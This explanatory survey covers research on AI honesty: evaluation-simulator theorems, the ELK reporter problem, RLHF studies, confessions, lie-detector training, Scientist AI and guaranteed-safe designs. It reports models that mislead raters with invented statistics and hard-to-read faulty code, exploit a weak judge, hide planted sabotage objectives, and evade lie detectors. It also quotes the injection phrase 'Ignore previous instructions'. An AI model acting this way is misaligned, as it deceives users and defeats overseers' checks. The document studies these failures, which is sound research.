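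According to the paper's Theorem 4.1, honesty and truthfulness coincide when the system's observations are enough to determine Y and the system is capable enough, because its best guess is then always true. Being capable means choosing well even when circumstances change. For example, if the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a capable weather reporter stops relying on it and infers the wind from its other measurements. The proof uses an earlier result that a system close to this ideal of choosing well under changed circumstances must have learned a nearly correct causal model of its environment. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the best behaviour depends on the circumstances and the answer affects the reward only directly, so it doesn't cover an assistant whose reward depends on what users do after reading its answer.

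Rewarding true answers also encourages honesty in less capable systems, because a system pursuing this reward does best by giving the answer it believes is most likely. If an infallible video review rewards the first referee for each correct call, he does best by reporting what he believes, even though he will sometimes be wrong. This incentive becomes unreliable when the review is fallible or unavailable.

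### Learning to match the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a system that learns to label programs as correct or faulty. It earns 1 point when its label agrees with a human engineer's evaluation and 0 when it doesn't. An evaluation simulator is a system that gives the answer its evaluator would mark correct instead of the answer it believes. The human simulator in the vault is one example, but the evaluator can also be a program or another AI system.

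By Theorem 5.1, if an engineer makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the system can tell from what it observes that the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

Suppose the system is certain that a program contains a particular kind of fault. If the engineer overlooks such faults 30% of the time, and the system can't predict when, the answer "faulty" earns 0.7 points on average and "correct" earns 0.3, so the honest answer still scores higher. If she overlooks them 80% of the time, "correct" earns 0.8 points and "faulty" only 0.2, so the system scores higher by giving an answer it believes is false. An engineer who makes many random mistakes may therefore do less harm than one who makes few but consistently overlooks one kind of fault.

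Theorem 5.2 assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes during training, perhaps because the developers chose only programs that she could assess with confidence. She would still miss some subtle faults in other programs. On the training programs, a system that aims to match the truth and a system that aims to match her verdict give the same answers and earn the same perfect score. If the training method might produce any system with a perfect score, it might produce the one that aims to match her verdict. If that system later receives a program with a fault she would have missed, it will output "correct".

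Economists and statisticians have designed payments that make honesty profitable. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. But the auction works because the winner receives the item and pays for it. A deployed assistant usually gets no reward for answering a user, so any honesty it has must carry over from training.

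### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 5.2 is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that this kind of training cannot guarantee honesty, but it gives no probability of dishonesty. The theorem would hold whether a method produced an evaluation simulator once in a million attempts or every time.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent between equally capable systems. Training is indifferent in the paper's sense if, for all the developers know, it could produce either system. The assumption is therefore about the developers' knowledge as well as the training method. If they had good evidence that their method favoured honest systems, the theorem wouldn't apply to it. They have no such evidence now, so the assumption is reasonable, but further research could make it false.

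The developers in the theorem also base their feedback on behaviour alone. Scoring answers cannot distinguish two systems that give identical answers. The systems may still compute those answers differently, since a direct translator uses the location of the diamond while a human simulator uses a model of the person watching. Feedback on these computations could distinguish the two systems if researchers could read the computations reliably. The truth probes described earlier make some progress towards this, but they often fail on new kinds of statement.

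Friedl and colleagues further assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about sunshine refers to something in the system's model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, describes the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. If the vault's predictor represented only what is at each point in space, a translator could still search those points for the diamond and report whether it is inside. But if a system's model contained nothing that corresponded to a diamond, it would be unclear what an honest answer was. Dropping the assumption of shared variables makes the problem harder, so it mainly weakens the reassuring result that capable systems are truthful whenever they are honest.

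### Could learning favour honesty?

Training may find one reporter more easily than another with the same training score. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favour the direct translator. Penalising complexity works only if the translator is simpler than the human simulator. The simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, and that model stays the same size as the predictor grows. The translator needs only a way to express each human concept in the predictor's terms, but this may become more complicated as the predictor grows. If the simulator takes 100 units to describe and the translator 40, the penalty favours the translator. If a larger predictor raises the translator's size to 300, the penalty favours the simulator.

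"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats penalising computation as more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happened to the diamond, and a translator can reuse that work, whereas a simulator has to reason separately about what a person would believe. This advantage disappears if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes little computation.

People could also check whether the reporter's answers are consistent across cases. If two break-ins were nearly identical but the tampering was visible in only one, a human simulator would report tampering only in that one, and a careful reader might notice the odd pattern. The simulator could learn to invent stories that fit together, but keeping many stories consistent may take more computation than reporting the truth.

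Christiano and colleagues found a possible failure for each penalty, but they reject a method if they can describe even one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some method could meet this standard. A developer might reasonably accept a method that usually works.

Pretraining on human writing gives language models a detailed model of what people believe and say. Simulating a human evaluator may therefore require little additional learning, which may lead training to favour simulation. But the same writing also contains a great deal of accurate information about the world, so experiments are needed to determine whether training favours simulating the evaluator or reporting what the model believes.

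### Raters who approve wrong answers

In the formal model, the evaluator's verdict doesn't depend on the system's answer. Human raters read the answer first, often with an argument for it, so a system can also earn more reward by changing their minds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training leads systems to do this.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

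The researchers trained the question-answering model, based on Llama-2-7B, with two alternative reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of users on the website Chatbot Arena. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. In all three cases, raters approved more of the outputs after training, but the share that were correct barely rose.

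| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the question-answering model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. One answer included invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the raters' tests. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds compared with 540) but made more mistakes.

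When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, which fits Theorem 5.1. But the experiment doesn't show that the models were dishonest in Friedl and colleagues' sense, because the researchers measured whether answers were correct, not what the models believed. A model could have learned to argue more persuasively for answers that its own estimates favoured.

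These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models had 7 billion parameters and the raters had little time. Later work found related problems in other settings. In the simulated marketplace described earlier, Liang and colleagues report that the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48% after RLHF, while misleading language became more common. *RLHS* (2025) attributes part of the problem to timing, because people usually rate advice before they experience its consequences. It simulates the consequences before collecting the rating, and the resulting models served users' underlying interests better. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions on the preference data that link a bias in the reward to a change in the model's behaviour. These conditions could help developers find the bias before training.

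### Models with planted secrets

Researchers often test whether a method can elicit hidden information by planting the information themselves, so that they know what is hidden. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them when questioned. They then gave the models hidden objectives in sabotage tasks and interrogated them. The training made the models more likely to reveal details of these objectives, even when the prompt pressured them not to. Honesty about errors that anyone could check thus carried over to objectives that the training didn't cover. Theorem 5.2 implies that developers can't take this kind of generalisation for granted.

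*Split Personality Training* tries to obtain honest reports from a second persona, which reviews the model's main answer. If an outside reviewer could write the persona's training reports from the answer alone, the model could learn to imitate that reviewer without using any knowledge of its own. A separate language model writes these reports, so the researchers give it two sets of instructions, only one of which introduces a bias, and tell it which response came from which. Imitating a reviewer who sees only the answer is then no longer enough, but the model might still learn to imitate one who has seen the instructions, just as the vault reporter imitated a more thorough observer.

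Planted secrets may also be easier to detect than problems that arise by accident. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write faulty code in response to a trigger, and their probe detected that code with an AUROC of 0.993. When Wen and colleagues applied a similar method to the models they had trained with RLHF, it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the probe had nothing to detect because these models didn't represent their wrong answers as wrong.

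### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described a way to reward honesty separately from everything else. After giving its main answer, a model writes a confession in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. The confession does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that has cheated is not penalized for admitting it.

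In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the numbers were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed to meet the requirement.

OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model did what it was told. If it broke instructions in half of them, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

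In another experiment relevant to evaluation simulators, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the main answers and the confessions. During training, the main answers increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes, but the confessions became more accurate. Admitting the exploitation was apparently an easier way to earn the confession reward than inventing a story that would satisfy the judge.

OpenAI's explanation, like the arguments of Christiano and colleagues, is about what training tends to favour. It assumes that a truthful account with evidence is generally easier to produce than a convincing false one. That is plausible for a miscounted sentence, because the evidence is in the text. It is less certain when the judge can't check the account and would readily believe a simple "I followed all the instructions". The theorem still applies to confessions, because a judge that is always right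 in training may be wrong later. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says it used relatively little data and computation.

### Feedback from inside the model

A developer could also include a truth probe in the reward, which goes beyond the behavioural feedback in the theorem. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) studies preference training with such a detector. In one example it examines closely, the detector responded strongly to whether an answer was true but also relied to some extent on irrelevant features. As the title suggests, training against a detector can teach a model to evade the detector instead of being honest. A developer who trains with one detector therefore needs an independent way to check the result.

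*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a model's ability to simulate evaluators. During training, the model learns how answers would fare under oversight of varying quality. After training, developers ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator would judge it. They hope the model already knows enough to work out what such an evaluator would accept. But training never includes an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate from weaker ones. It might learn to answer for an evaluator who is merely more careful than those used in training and shares their blind spots.

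Developers can also find ways to check more facts. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. The developers of the weather reporter could similarly install sunshine recorders at a few stations, keep the readings out of training, and count how often the system was right about sunshine there. A good result would be evidence that it also reports its best guess at stations without a recorder, provided it couldn't tell which stations had one.

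## What designs have been proposed for a system that aims at truth?

Most of the methods described so far are meant to correct a language model's output. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in 2018 for his work on neural networks, wants to train a network to estimate what is true instead of predicting what people write. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called the proposed system Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions.

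Their main motive is safety. They fear that a network trained to imitate people also picks up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for pleasing people teaches it to manipulate them. A system that only explains and predicts could help scientists or check the actions that other AI systems propose. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, worked out the mathematics of the predicting part. Their design has three stages.

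### Turning text into records

In 2025 the Flat Earth Society claimed in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². A language model trained on this page becomes slightly more likely to produce the same words. Scientist AI would first convert the sentence into a record that the society made this claim in its FAQ in 2025, which is true even though the claim itself is false.

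Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. They reserve a separate factual form for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. They record everything else, including tweets and the claims in scientific papers, as communication acts with a source and date. This also turns sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", into statements that can be, such as "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" People who disagree about whether moral claims can be true can still agree that a certain person made one.

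Instructions planted in a web page also become less effective, because the system records "Ignore previous instructions" as words the page contained. An attacker could still target the program that converts pages into these records.

Nobody has published that program. The paper lists requirements for it but gives no finished algorithm, and one of its examples shows why writing one will be hard. The paper puts "The Earth orbits the Sun" in the factual form. But that sentence is a theory that explains many measurements, not a measurement, a program's output or a proof, and elsewhere the paper says that theories found in text should count as communication acts. The converter would have to settle an enormous number of such cases, and its mistakes would matter because the next stage takes everything in the factual form as given.

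### Estimating what is true

In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns from the records. It receives a statement y and some context x, and outputs Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Training pushes this estimate towards

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is the set of n records, and P_0 is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any data and favours theories with short descriptions. The result, the posterior P_n, cannot be calculated exactly in practice, so the network approximates it.

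The Predictor could explain the flat-Earth record by the Earth really accelerating upward, or by the writers belonging to a group with false beliefs. The design requires the network to include the first explanation, because for any record of the form "A wrote X", "X is true" must be among the latent variables used to explain it. The network therefore has to assign a probability to "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". A high probability would fit badly with other records, such as measurements that put gravity at about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 at the poles. The group's beliefs explain the FAQ better, and would still do so if a million pages repeated it.

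Without this rule, the network could learn who tends to write what without ever estimating who is right. It would also be trained very little on the factual form outside science and mathematics, because nearly all records about history or politics are communication acts. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to come to use facts as explanations because one fact can account for many records at once, in different languages and from people who don't know each other.

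A user can then ask what the Flat Earth Society would say and, separately, whether that is true. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that users of an ordinary language model only ever get the first kind of answer, what a person would say.

Some questions need more thought than one pass through the network allows. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might help, and the Predictor judges them. Suppose the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, and the Explainer proposes a lemma. If the Predictor gives the lemma a probability of 0.9, and the conjecture 0.95 if the lemma is true and 0.1 if it is false, then the probability of the conjecture is

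0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865

The full system would sample several sets of latent statements and average the results. If the Predictor had given the conjecture a probability of 0.4 when asked directly, at least one of its probabilities must be wrong, and the training objective penalises such inconsistencies. The explanation shows the user the lemma, which contributed to the result, unlike a citation that an assistant finds after writing its answer.

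### Releasing or withholding the answer

In the third stage, an ordinary program called the scaffold decides what the user sees. Suppose a student asks whether the Earth is accelerating upward, and the Predictor's answer is 0.0001. Before releasing it, the scaffold asks the Predictor about some harm H that the developers have specified. If p₁ is the probability of H when the answer goes out and p₀ the probability when it doesn't, the scaffold withholds the answer if

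ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

The student's answer doesn't change the probability of H, so the left side is zero and the scaffold releases the answer. If an answer about a poison raised the probability of H from 0.5% to 1%, the left side would be 0.70, and the scaffold would block the answer if the threshold α were 0.5.

This check, called the guardrail, evaluates one answer at a time. An answer that adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm passes easily, but a thousand such increases, if they added up, would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore also need the risk to stay acceptable over the whole period of use, which developers would have to check or assume. The guardrail also treats not answering as safe, which is wrong when someone asks how to stop heavy bleeding.

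### Why effects must not earn rewards

Forecasts can change what they predict. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail this week. If it publishes a 10% chance, customers stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected squared error is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore learn to publish the second and cause a bank run.

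Bengio and colleagues rule this out by forbidding any training signal that depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers. The network learns from a fixed set of records. Developers may not choose between saved versions of the network based on how each version's answers turned out in use, though they may add later events to the data for a new training run. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its answers, as the guardrail requires. When several forecasts would be accurate once published, as with the bank, the scaffold chooses between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as picking the one that would lead to the least harm.

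The paper calls this property consequence-invariance and the resulting Predictor disinterested. Roughly, the formal version requires training to treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a relabelling of futures that are equally likely under the prior, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. The paper acknowledges that this condition is difficult to test from outside, and that its exact relation to the informal rule needs more work. Companies would also find the rule hard to follow, since they routinely improve their products according to how customers respond.

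### What the accuracy claims assume

The paper's most useful result about accuracy is that confident errors become rare. With a margin of 0.1, for example, a confident error is a question to which the Predictor gives a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. The share of such questions falls to zero as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on almost all the questions people ask, and the result follows from that assumption in a few lines. The proof doesn't give a rate, so a developer can't tell how many confident errors remain after a given amount of training.

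The posterior can also be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad. "Honest" here means that the system reports what its data and prior support, regardless of the effect on the listener.

Bengio (2025) described the guarantee as one-sided in a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. With enough data and computation, people could trust the system when it is confident that something is true or false, but it might answer "I don't know" about something it could have worked out. This argument applies to statements that follow from the data, and whether a future harm will occur doesn't. Bengio therefore proposes asking about the harm's posterior probability instead. The statement "The posterior probability of this harm is between 90% and 95%" is already true or false, although calculating which may take a great deal of computation.

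Outside science, the design works only if the factual form keeps its meaning. For example, no instrument can settle the statement "The mayor resigned because of her health," and every record about it comes from someone with an interest in the matter. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor will understand such statements as claims about the world. They support this assumption with informal arguments and say developers should test it. They suggest comparing the Predictor's answers to a claim and to a record that someone made the claim, and checking that paraphrases and translations get the same probability.

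They also say the Predictor should not start from an existing language model. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach can reuse today's tools and is close to current designs, but a developer would still have to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

### The safety bound

Training always stops somewhere short of the posterior, and the network it stops at might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. They sort predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Their main theorem says that at every step t of training,

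ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step t. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band before training, and training multiplies this share by no more than 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If training could multiply it by a trillion, the bound would be 1 and useless.

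The proof only averages over the bands, so its result depends entirely on the two numbers. According to the paper, neither can be calculated directly in practice.

They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires it to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had a 1 in 100 chance and all were independent, the share of dangerous predictors would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the errors may well be correlated because the same network makes all 10,000 judgements. If it has picked up one mistaken rule, such as that flattery never hurts a lonely person, it may misjudge thousands of replies. The share of dangerous predictors then depends on how common the rule is, which could be far from negligible. In an appendix, they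 concede that the argument for rarity weakens if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

As for C_bad, Bengio used Go in his talk to show how unlikely it is to reach a goal by chance. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, a random player has a 10^−200 chance of playing well throughout. Go programs learn to win because their training rewards winning. The ban on rewarding effects should keep the Predictor from getting a comparable training signal towards harm.

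But accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them. So the bound depends on the claim that training for accuracy doesn't also favor dangerous networks. It could favor them if, for example, a network that predicts people well has learned to plan as they do. The paper requires such accidental links between accuracy and danger to be weak. It proposes testing whether the signals that training uses could predict which networks are dangerous. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

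The theorem does not cover hazards for which the data contain no evidence. The definition of "dangerous" uses the posterior probability of harm, so a predictor that gives a hazard a low probability counts as safe if the posterior does too.

### Does the impossibility result apply?

Friedl and colleagues write that their results on eliciting knowledge also cover systems that aren't agents, and they name Scientist AI as an example. Their theorem depends on training favoring neither an honest system nor one that simulates its evaluator. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both this paper and the Scientist AI paper, so the two don't come from rival groups.

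In theory, Scientist AI's objective has a single best solution, which fixes the probability of every statement, including those about latent variables. Perfect training would therefore not treat conflicting answers as equally good. Bengio and colleagues add that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into sentences whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. They accept that the network may hold beliefs it can't express in words, and claim only a partial solution. In their view, the safety bound doesn't need a full one, because a system that was secretly scheming would still have to make many coordinated errors.

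However, a single best solution doesn't settle what the sentences mean. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, the records are camera footage and inspectors' reports. "The diamond is in the vault" could mean that the diamond is there, or that a careful inspector would conclude it is. Theories built on either reading might explain those records about equally well. The paper argues that the ordinary reading also fits paraphrases, measurements and everything else people say about diamonds, while an odd reading takes longer to describe. This argument is convincing where measurements exist, but less so where human judgement is the only evidence.

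When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of latent variables would drift. He suggested checking them against how a normal language model interprets the same words. That would catch major misreadings, but a model trained on human text may well share the inspector's point of view.

A partial solution is also more useful for guardrails than for people seeking information. A guardrail that can't determine whether an action is harmful can block the action. An assistant that has identified why a patient is ill but answers "unknown" has failed at its job, even though it hasn't lied.

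### Experiments and outside criticism

LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal to build Scientist AI. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments but reports no results. The one experimental study on LawZero's *Research* page tests whether existing language models detect when researchers disturb their activations. None of the work listed there involves training a Scientist AI predictor, though the list is incomplete.

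A LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the system would be unsafe even if it worked. If someone asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could block that answer, but only if the developers had already counted such an agent as a harm. The safety argument also explicitly excludes people who misuse an honest predictor. The post further objects that good science requires seeking information. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold do this by searching databases or running programs, as long as the results reach the Predictor as converted records and never as rewards.

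LawZero also plans to build an agent from the Predictor. A program could query the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, and then take that action. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent much cleverer than its guardrail could find actions the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people trick chatbots into breaking their rules. He wants the Predictor to estimate how reliable its answers are, so that it can reject questions it can't answer reliably.

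### Honesty as part of a model's character

AI companies have instead written down how a model should behave and trained it accordingly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone. This includes white lies and false impressions deliberately created with true statements. Claude should also state its confidence accurately and, unless there are good reasons not to, volunteer useful information. The rules apply to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay written on request isn't a lie.

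OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, forbids misleading users by making false statements or deliberately leaving out something important. It also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking is close to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend, because both place no answer above a wrong one.

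Anthropic says Claude itself uses the constitution to generate training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible replies. OpenAI has trained its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, in which the model learns the text of safety rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. A second model with access to the rules then scores the answers.

Both methods depend on a judge that can be fooled, and writing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released, and soon withdrew, a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

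The companies measure the results with difficult prompts and tests such as MASK, but these methods can't show whether a model will be honest when nobody can check. Still, this is the only one of the three routes with products that people use everyday, and people do discover its failures.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others proposed a family of designs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Each design has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the verifier can't prove this, it may instead give an upper limit on the probability of failure.

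For a program that controls railway signals, the world model would describe how trains move and brake, and the specification would forbid two trains on the same section of track. The verifier would prove that no sequence of signals leads to this. But if the world model leaves out wet leaves on the rails, which make braking distances longer, the trains may still collide even though the proof is valid. Similarly, a Lean proof can be valid even if its formal statement differs from the theorem the mathematician had in mind. In the railway case, the formal statement also has to describe part of the physical world.

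In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a LessWrong post, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs hold for models and not for the world, and that models of complicated things such as the human body are too approximate to support strong guarantees. Supporters of formal verification can point to narrow successes like seL4, an operating-system kernel whose code researchers proved correct in 2009, assuming the hardware works. A signal controller is a plausible next step. An assistant that answers questions about anything is a much worse fit, because nobody can write a specification of "true" that covers every question. Scientist AI avoids that difficulty by learning its world model from data and estimating probabilities, and so gives up the proof.

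### How the three compare

| | Scientist AI | Trained character | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling the world | Causal theories learned from dated, attributed records | Whatever the language model has learned | An explicit model that people can inspect |
| Checking claims | Probabilities must fit the records and one another | Left to search and other tools | Proof or probability limit, relative to the model |
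| Understanding the user | Left mostly to the scaffold | Written rules against misleading and flattering people | Not addressed |
| Honest reporting | The aim of training, guaranteed only in the limit | Rewarded by judges who can be fooled | Not addressed, since it certifies effects |

The dates in Scientist AI's records would help with Archive's error about the mayor. "The county's list named Ms Hall as mayor in March" and "Ms Hall is mayor today" are different statements. Because mayors sometimes resign, a good predictor would give the second a lower probability as the months pass, even before anyone reported a resignation. The scaffold could supply the new list once the county had published it. Neither of the other designs has anything like this built in.

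Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules work better for the traveller who asks about the train to York, if the model follows them. "The timetable has one at 22:40" is true even though the railway has cancelled the train, so the Predictor would give it a probability close to 1. The guardrail would let it through unless someone had listed a wasted evening as a harm. The rules forbid this kind of true but misleading answer.

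A developer could combine the two by having a language model with a trained character talk to the traveller, while a separate predictor estimates whether each reply is true and what he would believe after reading it. LawZero's plan to use the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents is a first step in this direction, although it checks for harm and not for false impressions. The developer would have to avoid training the language model on the predictor's estimates, because that could teach the model to evade detection, as training against a lie detector can.
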